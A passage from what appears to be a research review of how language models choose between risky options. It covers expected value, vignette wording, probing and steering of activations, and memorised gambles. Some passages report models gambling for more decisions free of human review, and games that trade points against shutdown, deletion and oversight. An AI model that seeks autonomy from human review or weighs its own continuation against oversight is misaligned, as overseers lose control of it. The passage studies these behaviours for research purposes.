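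The two results are compatible because comparing two token scenarios directly can detect a difference that comparing each with the baseline misses. The difference between choosing for a person and choosing for another AI is only 1.5 tokens of the gamble's 20-token range, or 0.075 on the scale of u. The baseline falls between these two scenarios, so each differs from it by even less.

### Ignoring the story or adding to it

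Mikaelson and colleagues are uneasy about the models that disregard context, noting that GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro ignore diminishing returns and are largely unaffected by legal or ethical constraints. On this reading, the newer models calculate well but do not account for what the numbers are worth.

The main objection is that most of the vignettes state only quantities. The crop vignette mentions a prolonged drought, but it doesn't say that people will starve if the harvest is one tonne per hectare. A model that maximises the average harvest may be answering the question as written, while a cautious model may be assuming that a poor harvest would cause famine, which the prompt doesn't mention.

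The pension vignette shows how much such additions matter. The model manages a pension fund for teachers and chooses between a sure annual return and an even chance of 12% or 2% a year for ten years. The printed returns average 7%, but because returns compound, the fund would grow to either 3.11 or 1.22 times its size, or 2.16 times on average. A sure return would have to be about 8% to match that. The table shows the sure return at which each chooser would be indifferent. The last three choosers apply their utility to the fund's size after ten years.

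| Chooser | Sure annual return |
|---|---|
| Number-only EV | 7.0% |
| Risk-neutral about the final amount | 8.0% |
| Square-root utility | 7.5% |
| Logarithmic utility | 6.9% |
| Power utility with r = 2 | 5.8% |

A risk-neutral chooser who takes the ten years into account would find the gamble more attractive than one who uses number-only EV. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash still had risk premiums below −20%, which means they switched below 5.6%. So they don't use number-only EV everywhere, and to be this cautious they would need a power utility with r slightly above 2, or some other reason to avoid a low return.

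The models' written answers usually included such a reason. They mentioned fixed pension obligations, funding shortfalls and a fund manager's duties, none of which are explicitly stated in the prompt. These explanations may not have determined the choices, but they show that the same added fact can support either option. In one answer, Gemini rejected the gamble, explaining that a 2% return could leave the fund short. In another, it chose the gamble, explaining that pension funds typically assume returns of 6.5% to 7.5%, so a certain 5% would almost guarantee a shortfall.

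Suppose a fund must choose between a sure 5% annual return and a gamble with a 50% chance of returning at least 7%. If the fund needs 7%, only the gamble can meet the requirement. If it needs 4%, the sure return always does. An experimenter could state the required return in the prompt and change only that figure. A model that chooses by the value the prompt gives each outcome should respond to the change, while one that averages the printed returns should not.

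In the autonomy vignette, the AI chooses between two governance frameworks. One lets it make a fixed number of decisions without human review. The other allows 80 or 10 per 100, depending on whether errors in the framework trigger a safety review. When the sure option was 34, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash compared it with the gamble's average of 45 and chose the gamble. Choosing by expected value here assumes that more autonomy is better or that the AI should maximise it, and neither assumption is in the prompt.

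Opus 5 took the sure option even when it allowed only 14 decisions, and wrote that it didn't value independence for its own sake. But a simple dislike of autonomy can't explain its choices. A model that wanted as little autonomy as possible would gamble when the sure option was 60, because the gamble averages only 45. Opus 5's switching point was near 10, so it generally took the sure option at higher levels too. Its choices fit better with avoiding a framework that might contain errors, a possibility mentioned in the prompt. This vignette therefore gives little reason to call Opus 5's caution a mistake, or to call the EV answer a better reading of the prompt.

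Other prompts in the study state what a bad outcome would cause, such as a bridge closing or the authorities seizing a bank. Some models were cautious in these cases, and rewording the prompt hardly changed their choices. Rewording moved the certainty equivalent by 0.01 to 0.06 on the normalised scale in three such cases, compared with 0.15 to 0.24 in three cases with no stated consequence. In some vignettes, including the one about crops, most of the movement came from adding a sentence that told the model to maximise the quantity in question.

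This evidence supports parts of both readings. Some models respond when the prompt gives a reason to avoid the worst outcome, which expected value calculated from the numbers alone can't explain. Their caution is less stable when the prompt leaves the goal open, as would be expected if they were guessing what mattered.

### Penalties of stated intensity

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) also varied what the numbers stand for, by attaching the same intensity scale to different penalties. Eight models played a game in which choosing 1, 2 or 3 earned that many points. The stated goal was to maximise points, but choosing 3 also brought a penalty of intensity 0 to 10. Five versions of the game each used a different penalty: reduced computing power, restricted capabilities, shutdown, human oversight or a chance of deletion. A sixth version instead offered free time for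 choosing 2. The models answered 50 times at each intensity level.

If the stated intensity matters, a model should choose 3 when the penalty is mild and switch to 2 when it becomes severe enough. Of the 48 combinations of model and condition, 23 showed a reliable effect of intensity, and 15 of those had a switching point within the scale. Only five met the researchers' criteria for a large and orderly change, and 26 showed no meaningful trade-off.

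A model that always chooses 3 may still be coherent, because it is pursuing the goal stated in the prompt. Models that respond to one penalty but not to another with the same numerals are more revealing. Claude Opus 4.1 always chose 3 when there was no chance of deletion and stopped doing so at the first increase in that chance, but it showed no meaningful trade-off for any other penalty, so its choices depended on what the scale measured.

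Deletion is the closest of these penalties to a gamble, because its scale represents a probability from 0% to 100%. Suppose a model treats deletion as a loss of D points. Choosing 3 instead of 2 earns one extra point, so the model should switch when

p × D = 1, or p = 1/D

Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted a 40% chance of deletion but not a 50% chance, so it behaved as if deletion were as bad as losing between 2 and 2.5 points. Opus 4.1 refused even a 10% chance, which implies that it treated deletion as at least as bad as losing 10 points. Both switched in the right direction, but the prompt doesn't give deletion a point value, so neither switching point is more correct.

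Deletion could also matter because it would prevent the model from earning points in later rounds. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck tested this by telling the models that it was the final round. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.1 responded to deletion almost as before, which counts against this explanation. GPT-5's response to restricted capabilities was no longer statistically significant, but its estimated slope weakened only from −0.20 to −0.16. This test used 10 answers per level instead of 50, which could explain the loss of significance.

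The game comes from *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024), which tested nine models that newer ones have since replaced. The penalties and rewards were stated levels of pain and pleasure. In at least one version of the game, four of the nine models switched their choice once the level passed a threshold. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain at every intensity, so the number did not affect their choices.

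Keeling and colleagues also replaced the numerical scale with words, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Cohere's Command R+ switched from earning points to avoiding pain on both scales, while GPT-4o made a clear switch only with numbers. Some models seemed to misunderstand how the words were ranked. Command R+ gave up points to avoid "extremely intense" pain but not "excruciating" pain. When the pain was "excruciating", Claude 3 Opus chose option 1 in 46 of 50 answers, although option 2 earned more points and was also painless.

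### The missing test with two units

A more direct test would be to state the same risky choice in two different units, keeping the value of each amount the same so that only the numbers change. No published experiment on language models appears to have done this, although a few come close.

The pound gambles and the stock-price choices in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* used the same grid of numbers, but pounds and percentages have no fixed exchange rate. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) used two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which the prompt described as equal in value. The gamble paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability, and the models compared it with sure amounts. This design can show whether a model prefers one currency. But because the currencies are equal in value, the printed numbers always match the stated values, so the design can't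 show whether a model chooses by the stated values or by an expected value calculated from the numbers alone.

*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) changed the numerals while keeping the value constant. It estimated how much models would pay for features such as a view, with prices either in Hong Kong dollars or converted to US dollars at 0.13 US dollars per Hong Kong dollar. The results were broadly similar in both currencies, though they differed for some models and features.

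This evidence is stronger than it may seem, because converting the currency changes the number in the price but leaves the view the same. If a model treated each printed unit of price as equally costly in both versions, it would pay the same number of US dollars as Hong Kong dollars for the view, which is about 7.7 times as much money. The broadly similar results in the two currencies count against this. However, a model could have compared the prices as ratios without converting them. The choices also involved no gambles.

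Changing one side of the token ladder would provide the missing test. The gamble would still pay 20 tokens or nothing, but the sure amount would be in dollars, and the prompt would state what a token is worth. The table shows where four choosers would switch, ignoring the gaps between steps. The cautious chooser values the gamble at 8 tokens.

| Sure amount | Value of a token | Size rule | Number-only EV | Stated value, risk-neutral | Stated value, cautious |
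|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | not stated | 20 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Dollars | $1.50 | $20 | $10 | $15 | $12 |
| Dollars | $0.50 | $20 | $10 | $5 | $4 |

The ladder would have to run from below 4 to above 20 to include all of these points. A single row wouldn't be enough, because a very cautious model that goes by stated value could also switch at $10 when a token is worth $1.50. But across the rows, that model's switching point would move in proportion to the exchange rate, while a model following number-only EV would keep switching at the same printed number.

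## Evidence from written reasoning and internal activity

A formula can predict a model's choices without describing how the model made them. Ge and colleagues predicted the choices of reasoning models almost perfectly with a four-parameter version of prospect theory, but plain expected value (EV) gives the same answers to their basic questions. To learn more about how a model chooses, researchers can study the reasoning it writes before it answers, or the numbers it computes internally as it reads the prompt.

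### Choices with and without written reasoning

Mikaelson and colleagues gave their token ladder to fifteen OpenAI models from five generations, GPT-4 to GPT-5.6. Some prompts asked the model to explain its thinking before choosing, and others asked for the answer alone. The researchers also varied whether the model saw all eleven sure amounts together or one at a time. They switched off hidden reasoning, so a model that answered directly could not write out a calculation first.

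The early models were closer to risk neutrality when they explained their thinking first or saw the amounts together. Both effects shrank as the models improved. Averaged over the conditions, the certainty equivalent of the full-size models rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, where 9.5 is risk-neutral.

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that models try to calculate expected value whenever the format makes this easy. A model that writes "0.5 × 20 = 10" can use the result when it chooses, whereas a model that answers directly has to multiply and compare before writing its first word. The size rule predicts a gamble on every rung, so it doesn't explain the direct answers, which were too cautious.

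The effect of showing the amounts together may have a simpler explanation, which is that models switch halfway down the list. The sure amounts run from 5 to 15, so the midpoint is 10, which is also the gamble's EV. A model that switches there will look risk-neutral without calculating anything. A list from 5 to 25 would test this, because its midpoint is 15 while the gamble's EV is still 10.

Asking for an explanation makes calculation possible, but it may also favour whichever answer is easiest to justify, and a higher EV is a standard justification. To separate these effects, an experimenter could print the gamble's EV in the prompt and still ask for a direct answer. If the difficulty of the calculation caused the caution, most of the caution should disappear. More reasoning also made choices and prices more consistent in the pricing experiment, but either effect could also explain that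 result.

### What the models wrote

Mikaelson and colleagues also examined the reasoning of fourteen models, an older and a newer one from each of seven families, in replies to the realistic vignettes and the token ladder with money attached. They collected all 13,538 answers that chose the option with the lower expected value, and a sample of those that chose the higher one.

Two other language models, Qwen3.7-Max and Inkling, classified the replies. They saw the question, the reply, the chosen option and the correct expected values, but not which model had written the reply. The researchers used a classification only if the two models agreed well beyond chance, and a third model settled individual disagreements.

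Most of the answers that went against EV did not result from arithmetic errors. Eleven of the fourteen models stated an EV in at least 93% of these answers. The exceptions were GPT-5.6 (62%), GPT-4o (52%) and Llama 3.3 (31%). The stated figures were rarely wrong, and miscalculation explained at most 5% of any model's departures from EV, except in the GLM family, where it reached 11%.

When older models departed from expected value (EV), the usual reason was the scenario. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 put the scenario ahead of the numbers in a larger share of their answers than any of their successors did. Among answers that followed EV, the share that never engaged with the scenario rose from older to newer models in all seven families, with the sharpest rise from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that the older models could already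 calculate EV, and that the newer ones are more likely to act on it.

A model can calculate expected value correctly and still choose based on the story in the prompt. Claude Opus 5, which wasn't part of this comparison, did this in one reply to the pension fund vignette. It calculated that the gamble on 12% or 2% a year would multiply the fund by 2.16 on average over ten years, compared with 1.79 for a sure 6%, but it chose the sure return, citing the fund's obligations to retired teachers.

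The judges first marked some calculations of this kind as wrong because they didn't match the average printed return of 7%. The researchers found 82 replies that calculated something more specific to the situation, such as wealth after compounding, and 74 of them were about the pension fund. These replies are evidence against number-only EV, at least in the written calculation. Getting 2.16 requires the prompt's statement that the returns are annual and last for a decade. A model that only averaged 12 and 2 would not use that information.

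### What a written product adds to an even-chance gamble

A model's answers to even-chance gambles can't show whether it multiplied payoffs by probabilities or just averaged the payoffs, but its written reasoning can. In the vignette about AI autonomy, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote 0.50 × 80 + 0.50 × 10 = 45 and compared that with the sure 34. This calculation weights each payoff by its probability, rather than comparing 80 with 34 or averaging 80 and 10. If the choice depends on this calculation, the same method should also work when the chance is 20%.

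The number of replies that state an expected value is weaker evidence on this point, because a reply could reach the same 45 by adding the payoffs and dividing by two. A stricter analysis would count only replies that write the probability as a multiplier. It would also need some gambles with unequal odds, to check that the multiplier changes with the odds in the prompt.

The multiplications a model writes out are weaker evidence of whether it uses number-only expected value or stated value, because a risk-neutral model that goes by stated value could also leave the scenario out of its reply.

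The judges had no separate category for choosing the largest number. They sorted answers that went against EV into four categories: miscalculation, the scenario, an assumed attitude to risk, and another reason or none. An answer based on the size rule would probably have gone into the last category, or into one of the others if the model gave one of those reasons instead.

### Whether the reasoning produces the choice

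The main objection is that the written reasoning may not have produced the choice. A model could settle on an option while it reads the prompt and then write a calculation that supports it. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Writing an expected value also doesn't determine the answer. In their data, most models wrote one in nearly all the cases where they then chose the option with the lower expected value.

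An experiment in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) shows that a model's choice can depend on something absent from the text. The researchers altered a model's internal activity so that one of two meaningless "zones" became linked to a positive or negative state. They then stopped and asked the model to choose a zone. The alteration changed what the model wrote about the zones, and those words influenced its choice. But the choice also shifted when the visible text was identical and only the model's stored internal record of the earlier text differed.

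Two models could therefore write the same correct calculation and still choose differently. The experiment doesn't show that this happens with gambles, because the researchers created the hidden difference themselves.

A more direct test would change the written calculation. Suppose a model chooses between a sure $40 and a 20% chance of $100. The experimenter replaces "0.2 × 100 = 20" in its reasoning with "0.2 × 100 = 60" and lets the model continue. If the model now takes the gamble, the written result influences the choice. If it still takes the $40, it may have noticed the error, or the calculation may never have affected its choice.

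### Reading and changing internal activity

As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. A probe is a simple formula that estimates some quantity from these numbers. A linear probe has the form

estimate = w · a + b

where a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The researcher chooses w and b to fit prompts where the quantity is known, and then checks the estimates on other prompts. If the estimates are good, the activations contain information about the quantity. *Utility Engineering* (2025), for example, used linear probes to estimate how strongly a model preferred various outcomes, and the probes became more accurate in larger models.

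A probe can't show whether the model uses the information. For that, the researcher has to intervene, usually by adding a multiple of a direction v to the activations:

a′ = a + αv

The model then continues from the altered activations, and the researcher checks whether its output changes. This technique is called steering. For comparison, the researcher also tries random directions of the same size, since any large disturbance might affect the answer.

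*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) showed that probes could read the values of numbers in arithmetic problems from a model's activations. Pushing the activations towards a larger number changed the model's answer as intended in up to 73% of cases. This is good evidence that the model used the encoded number, and researchers could adapt the method to payoffs in a gamble.

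A probe may also find the wrong direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how this happens with ordinary regression. If the activations are described by uncorrelated directions, the weight on each direction is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + penalty)

and ordinary regression sets the penalty to zero. Suppose one direction has a covariance of 1 with the target and a variance of 4, while another has an accidental covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001. Their weights are 0.25 and 10, so the accidental direction dominates. A penalty of 0.1 changes the weights to about 0.24 and 0.01.

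Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with people's years of birth. The probe without a penalty fitted the data much better than the best penalised probe, with an error of 0.067 against 0.251. But intervening along its direction didn't bring the model's answers any closer to the intended decade, while intervening along the penalised probe's direction roughly halved the error in those answers. An intervention may therefore fail because of the probe used.

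### A small model trained only on arithmetic

Zhu and colleagues used internal representations to study where human-like choices might come from. In 2024 they trained Arithmetic-GPT, a small language model with about 10 million parameters, on a million equations of the kind needed to calculate EV, such as 0.5 × 100 = 50. The training data included no ordinary text or human choices.

The researchers trained one version on probabilities and amounts drawn evenly from their ranges, and another on more realistic ones, with many small amounts and many probabilities near 0% or 100%. For comparison, they also trained versions on equations with scrambled answers and left one version untrained.

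They then gave each version the EV calculations for gambles that people had faced, and fitted a regression to predict people's choices from its activations. The table shows how much of the variation in those choices the regression explained on held-out problems from choices13k, the large collection of gambles given to people.

| Source of the predictions | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic-GPT, realistic numbers | 57.7% |
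| Arithmetic-GPT, evenly drawn numbers | 56.4% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, realistic numbers with scrambled answers | 38.5% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, untrained | 33.1% |
| LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, reading the gambles as text | 54.0% |
| Neural network trained directly on human choices | 62.3% |

With no problems held out for testing, Arithmetic-GPT explained 70.8% of the variation in people's choices, compared with 51.5% for prospect theory and 31.6% for the difference in EV. The comparison with prospect theory favors Arithmetic-GPT, because its regression could use hundreds of activations, while prospect theory has only a few parameters. The scrambled and untrained versions are a fairer comparison because their regressions could use just as many activations. That comparison shows that learning correct arithmetic made the activations much more useful for predicting people's choices.

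In the version trained on realistic numbers, the activations also resembled the curves of prospect theory. A given difference counted for less between large amounts than between small ones, and the fitted probability curve had γ = 0.58, close to the 0.61 found in people. Zhu and colleagues conclude that human-like patterns could come from processing numbers, without any exposure to human language. But human-like curves aren't essential for prediction, because the version trained on evenly drawn numbers had less human-like curves and predicted choices almost as well.

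Arithmetic-GPT also never chose a gamble. A regression trained on human choices made the predictions. This matters because a model's activations can contain information about human choices that its answers hardly reflect, as they did for LLaMA. Without held-out problems, a regression on LLaMA's activations explained 66.2% of the variation in people's choices, but LLaMA's own choices explained only 14.2%.

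Calculation errors are also a less likely explanation for current models. LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct got the whole-number part of an expected value right in only 21% of one set of test equations and 39% of another, but most of the models that Mikaelson and colleagues studied made few mistakes when they wrote out an expected value.

### When readable information doesn't control the choice

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, combined a readout with an intervention to study the realization effect. This is people's tendency to take more risk after a loss that is still open, such as a fall in the price of a share they still own, and less after a loss they have settled. A test of EV would need the same method, though this experiment studied neither EV nor payoff size.

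The researchers first asked several models to choose a wager of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5 after various gains and losses. The answers depended on how the prompt described the outcome, but didn't follow the human pattern. For example, the models wagered more after larger settled losses, whereas people become more cautious.

They then examined activations in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. They used 756 pairs of prompts, one with an open outcome and one with a settled outcome, to calculate the average difference in activations at layer 18. The direction of this difference also separated open from settled outcomes in prompts not used to find it, including a set written by another model.

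A one-standard-deviation increase along the direction was associated with a wager 84 francs higher. After the researchers accounted for features of the prompts, such as the subject and the amount, the difference fell to 5 francs and was no longer statistically significant. An EV probe could also seem to predict choices until researchers account for payoff size, because gambles with higher EVs often have larger payoffs.

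Steering didn't reliably change the choices either. The researchers pushed the activations towards "settled" at four strengths and towards "open" at one, using 648 prompts. The median change in both the wager and the risk level was zero every time. The average wager rose slightly, by 7 to 15 francs, whichever way they pushed. If the direction controlled risk-taking, one push should have raised the wager and the other lowered it.

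The failure doesn't prove that the model ignored whether outcomes were settled. In a separate check, the researchers asked the model to classify each outcome as open or settled. Strong steering towards "settled" raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14% to 20%, so the intervention barely affected the model's answers about the information it was meant to change. The check used a slightly different direction, and some of its prompts repeated the instructions by mistake. About a quarter of the steered prompts also didn't yield a usable comparison.

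The choice of layer could also matter. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026), which traced a model's choices involving stated pain and pleasure, the effect of steering varied strongly by layer, and at layer 13 the same direction had the opposite effect. Walsh and Barkett steered at a single layer. Their result supports only the limited conclusion, for research on EV, that successfully probing a model for a quantity doesn't show that the model uses that quantity to choose.

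### Experiments that do move risky choices

Steering with other directions has worked better. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) had Gemma-2-9B make 3,000 choices between gambles and estimated its preference for each gamble. They used a penalised regression to find a direction in the model's activations that tracked these preferences. Shifting the activations along this direction made the model take more risks, and shifting them the opposite way made it more cautious. A direction based on words for risk and safety had little effect.

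The gambles used to find the successful direction all had the same possible payoffs, $0, $50 and $100, and differed only in their probabilities, so the direction can't have come from differences in payoff size. It could still track EV, the chance of winning $100, or a general sense that an option is attractive. The researchers tested it on four well-known choices, including one between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a sure $3,000. In each, the gamble had both the larger amount and the greater uncertainty, so the shift towards gambling doesn't show which of these quantities the intervention changed.

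In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) also steered risk-taking, in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The model chose between a sure 50 tokens and a 50% chance of n tokens. The gamble's EV is n/2 and its largest payoff is n, so the two always rise together and no analysis of these choices can separate their effects.

The closest experiment to the one needed here used strategic games instead of gambles. Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, gave four open models all 144 games in a standard catalogue. Each game has two players, two actions per player, and payoffs from 1 to 4. They defined the incentive as how much one action's expected payoff exceeds the other's if the opponent chooses at random.

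Probes could identify which action the incentive favoured in all four models. In three of them, probes could also identify a single payoff from the prompt about as well, although one payoff alone doesn't determine the better action. Steering along the incentive direction shifted two versions of Qwen2.5 towards the favoured action in all nine games where one action was always better for each player. A third model, Llama 3.1, gave mixed results, and the researchers didn't steer the fourth. The shifts were in how strongly the model favoured each answer. When the models generated new choices, the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

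The two Qwen models made the same choice in 96% of cases, but the signal helped predict choices better than the incentive alone only in the version trained to follow instructions. Models that make nearly identical choices may therefore use the same information differently.

This is better evidence about expected payoffs than a readout alone. But the incentive gives the opponent's two actions equal probability, so a model that ignored probability and just averaged the payoffs would show the same signal.

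### A test that would separate expected value from payoff size

A decisive test would use gambles in which EV and payoff size are uncorrelated, and would probe for and intervene on each quantity separately. No published study appears to have done this. The gambles could be modeled on the four problems in the second section, where the option with the larger prize has the higher EV in two of the four. A full experiment would need many such problems with different numbers.

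The researcher would fit one penalised probe to the difference in EV between the options and another to the difference in largest payoff. The two directions might still overlap inside the model. If both have length 1, the researcher can remove the overlap from the EV direction by calculating

v = v_EV − (v_EV · v_size) v_size

Pushing along v then changes the first probe's estimate without changing the second's. A similar formula gives a direction that changes the payoff size estimate without changing the EV estimate. If a model chooses by EV, only the first push should change its choices, and if it follows the size rule, only the second should. If it responds to both quantities, both pushes should change its choices.

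The EV probe could detect the answer the model is about to give rather than EV, because a model that follows EV usually chooses the option with the higher EV. The researcher could tell the model to choose the lower-EV option in half of the prompts, so that the EV difference no longer predicts the answer. Removing any part of the direction that directly favours the letter A or B would also help. When Ferraz and colleagues did this, they lost nearly all of the steering effect at layer 79 but kept most of it at layer 65.

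The test also needs a check that each push works. Pushing along the expected-value direction should change the number the model gives when asked for a gamble's expected value, and pushing along the largest-payoff direction should change the number it gives for the largest payoff. Without this check, a choice could stay the same because the push was too weak or applied at the wrong layer.

A researcher would need prompts with mixed units to tell whether a model's choices follow the expected value (EV) of the printed numbers alone or of the actual amounts. With some payoffs in dollars and others in cents, the researcher could fit one probe to the EV of the printed numbers and another to the EV after converting to a common unit, and intervene on each.

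Outside researchers can run such a test only on models whose internal activity they can read and change. For closed models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, whose choices are among the closest to number-only EV, they would need the developer's help.

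## Remembered experiments, wording and refusals

Gambles with varied odds, mixed units and uncorrelated payoffs can separate the effect of expected value (EV) from that of payoff size, but they don't rule out other explanations. The same problem may have appeared in a model's training data, or the order of the options may affect its choice. The model may also refuse some questions more often than others, which changes the sample of answers researchers analyse.

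### Published gambles and their answers

Many gambles used in studies of people are online, often with the participants' answers. *SimBench* (2025), a collection of tests of how well language models simulate people, lists 14,568 questions from choices13k, with an average of 17 responses each. Anyone can download them without registering. In one example, machine A pays $26 with a 95% chance and otherwise loses $1, while machine B pays $21 with a 95% chance and otherwise $23. A model that remembers the answers could choose A without calculating the EVs, which are $24.65 for A and $21.10 for B.

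A model that remembers a gamble could favor the option most people chose, which it would learn from experimental data, or the one with the higher expected value, which it might learn from a textbook. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) describes well-studied one-shot games as abundant in training data, and the same is probably true of famous gambles.

Researchers can test for recall by showing a model the published wording of a text among altered versions and asking which is the original. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), a study of geographic bias, shows why this test needs a comparison group. GPT-6 Luna favoured the original wording for 47.2% of 200 published descriptions of places, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The rate was also 47.2% for 200 unpublished descriptions, so the model may prefer unaltered text rather than remember the published descriptions.

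For gambles, the simplest control is to compare a published problem with new ones that have the same structure. A well-known example is an 80% chance of $4,000 against a sure $3,000. Doubling the amounts gives $8,000 and $6,000, and halving them gives $2,000 and $1,500. The gamble's EV is 6.7% above the sure amount in all three versions. A model whose caution depends on the stakes should change its answers gradually from the smallest version to the largest. If its answers to the original stand out from its answers to both new versions, recall is a more likely cause.

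Using new amounts doesn't remove all the influence of such experiments. A model may have learned from them the general idea that people prefer a sure amount, and it could apply that idea to numbers it has never seen.

### Copying the choices of other people

*Mimicry without understanding*, by Eldad Yechiam and Adi Tarabeih, tested imitation by putting the human choices in the prompt. The results therefore show how models respond to reports of human behaviour they are given, not what they remember from training.

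The main experiment used GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, both from 2024. The prompt described six coin-toss bets that each paid $6 on tails and cost some amount on heads. It also gave invented figures for how many people had accepted each bet, which made people look either loss-averse or gain-seeking.

| Lottery | Possible loss | EV | Accepted in the loss-averse report | Accepted in the gain-seeking report |
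|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2 | +$2.00 | 60% | 100% |
| B | $3 | +$1.50 | 50% | 90% |
| C | $4 | +$1.00 | 45% | 85% |
| D | $5 | +$0.50 | 40% | 80% |
| E | $6 | $0 | 25% | 65% |
| F | $7 | −$0.50 | 0% | 40% |

The prompt also gave the size of the experiment, either 43 or 10,583 people. Each model then accepted or rejected the same six lotteries, in 100 separate runs for each version of the prompt.

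Yechiam and Tarabeih summarised the answers with a loss-aversion coefficient, which measures how heavily a model weighs losses relative to gains:

λ = ½ × (6 / smallest rejected loss + 6 / largest accepted loss)

A model that maximises expected value accepts lotteries A to D and rejects F. It can either accept or reject E, which has an expected value of zero. The model's coefficient is about 0.93 if it accepts E and 1.1 if it rejects E.

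| Model | Loss-averse report, 10,583 people | Loss-averse report, 43 people | Gain-seeking report, 10,583 people | Gain-seeking report, 43 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 1.22 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.74 | 1.74 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

After the loss-averse report, Qwen's average was almost exactly 1.75, the score of a model that accepts only lotteries A and B. Accepting only those two nearly copies the reported majorities, and it means rejecting lotteries with expected values of $1 and 50 cents. GPT-4o's choices changed less, and mostly on lottery D.

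The models copied the reported results about equally whether the experiment had 43 people or 10,583. A reported share of 60% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points with 43 people, compared with 1 point with 10,583.

The gain-seeking report is less informative, because the reported majority accepted lotteries A to E and rejected F. An EV maximiser that accepts ties would make the same choices, so a model could match the report without copying it. GPT-4o also imitated the reports less when it answered all six lotteries together. The reports then affected its answers only when the gain and loss were equal.

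Another experiment added the abstract of a real review of loss aversion research to the prompt. GPT-4o's loss aversion coefficient was 1.79 when the review reported strong loss aversion in people, 1.04 when it reported almost none, and 1.09 with no abstract. But the prompt told the model to answer using only the information provided, so it may have been following that instruction.

### Newly written scenarios

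*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) tested models on new scenarios that they couldn't have seen in training. Each offered a sure 0.5 points, a 50% chance of 1 point or a 25% chance of 2 points, so every option had an expected value of 0.5 points. One version of each scenario presented the points as gains and another as protection against losses. Prospect theory predicts more risk-taking in the loss version.

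The five models, which included GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3, took more risks to avoid losses in some scenarios but not in others. In a scenario about a championship game, they chose the riskiest option 85.6% of the time when their team was losing and the safest option 88.8% of the time when the game was tied. The pattern reversed in a scenario about changing careers, where they chose the safe option 87.2% of the time for losses and 41.6% of the time for gains. In a scenario about a business merger, their choices were almost the same for losses and gains.

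Payne argues that this variation rules out simple memorisation, because a model that had memorised the rule "gamble when losing" would apply it everywhere. That is a good argument against a single memorised rule, but models could still have learned separate habits from writing about sport and careers. Payne's own explanation is that models learned such patterns from language.

The championship result may reflect the way a point's value depends on the score in the prompt, rather than a framing effect. In a tied game with two minutes left, a small certain lead could win the title, while a 25% chance of two points will probably leave the score unchanged. For a team 15 points behind, half a point is useless. A model that goes by stated value could therefore reasonably choose differently in the two versions.

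All the options had the same EV, so these choices are consistent with maximising it, but they count against the size rule. The riskiest option always showed the largest number, yet the models never chose it in the merger scenario. In three scenarios about international disputes, they chose it once in 720 usable answers.

Payne also gave GPT-4o and o3 the same problem in mathematical notation. The models called the options equivalent in 396 of 400 answers, and when they had to pick one, they always took the sure amount, so their choices no longer differed between gains and losses. However, o3's replies refer to a linear value function, as if the problem had specified one. If it did, the options were equivalent, and removing the story wasn't the only change.

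### Order, format and phrasing

Wording can affect a model's choices even on a problem it has never seen. Mikaelson and colleagues used their basic token ladder to test this in Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.6, making several kinds of change that shouldn't alter a real preference.

For one test, they wrote 37 versions of the prompt with the same content. Some changed "50% chance" to "5 in 10 times" or put the options in a table. Others rewrote the instructions in the style of a legal contract, a game show or a detective novel. For another test, they used 31 versions that mostly differed by a single added sentence, such as "It is a Tuesday" or "My poker group will see your answer." They also swapped the options, showed the sure amounts together or separately, and changed the format of the answer.

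The table gives the results in tokens. The first row is the standard deviation across repeats of the same prompt. The other rows show the gap between the highest and lowest certainty equivalents.

| What changed | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same prompt repeated) | 0.312 | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.034 |
| Phrasing and layout | 0.860 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
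| Added sentence | 0.907 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Order of the options | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sure amounts together or separate | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.431 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.022 |

Higher values of this measure mean less stability, so Opus 5 was the least stable of the four models. One sentence in the paper describes it as "substantially more stable than the other models", which contradicts the measure's definition and the rest of that paragraph.

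Changing the order of the options moved Opus 5's certainty equivalent by nearly a tenth of the gamble's EV, almost as much as having it choose for a person instead of for itself. If an experiment always showed the gamble first, an effect of order could therefore be mistaken for an attitude to risk.

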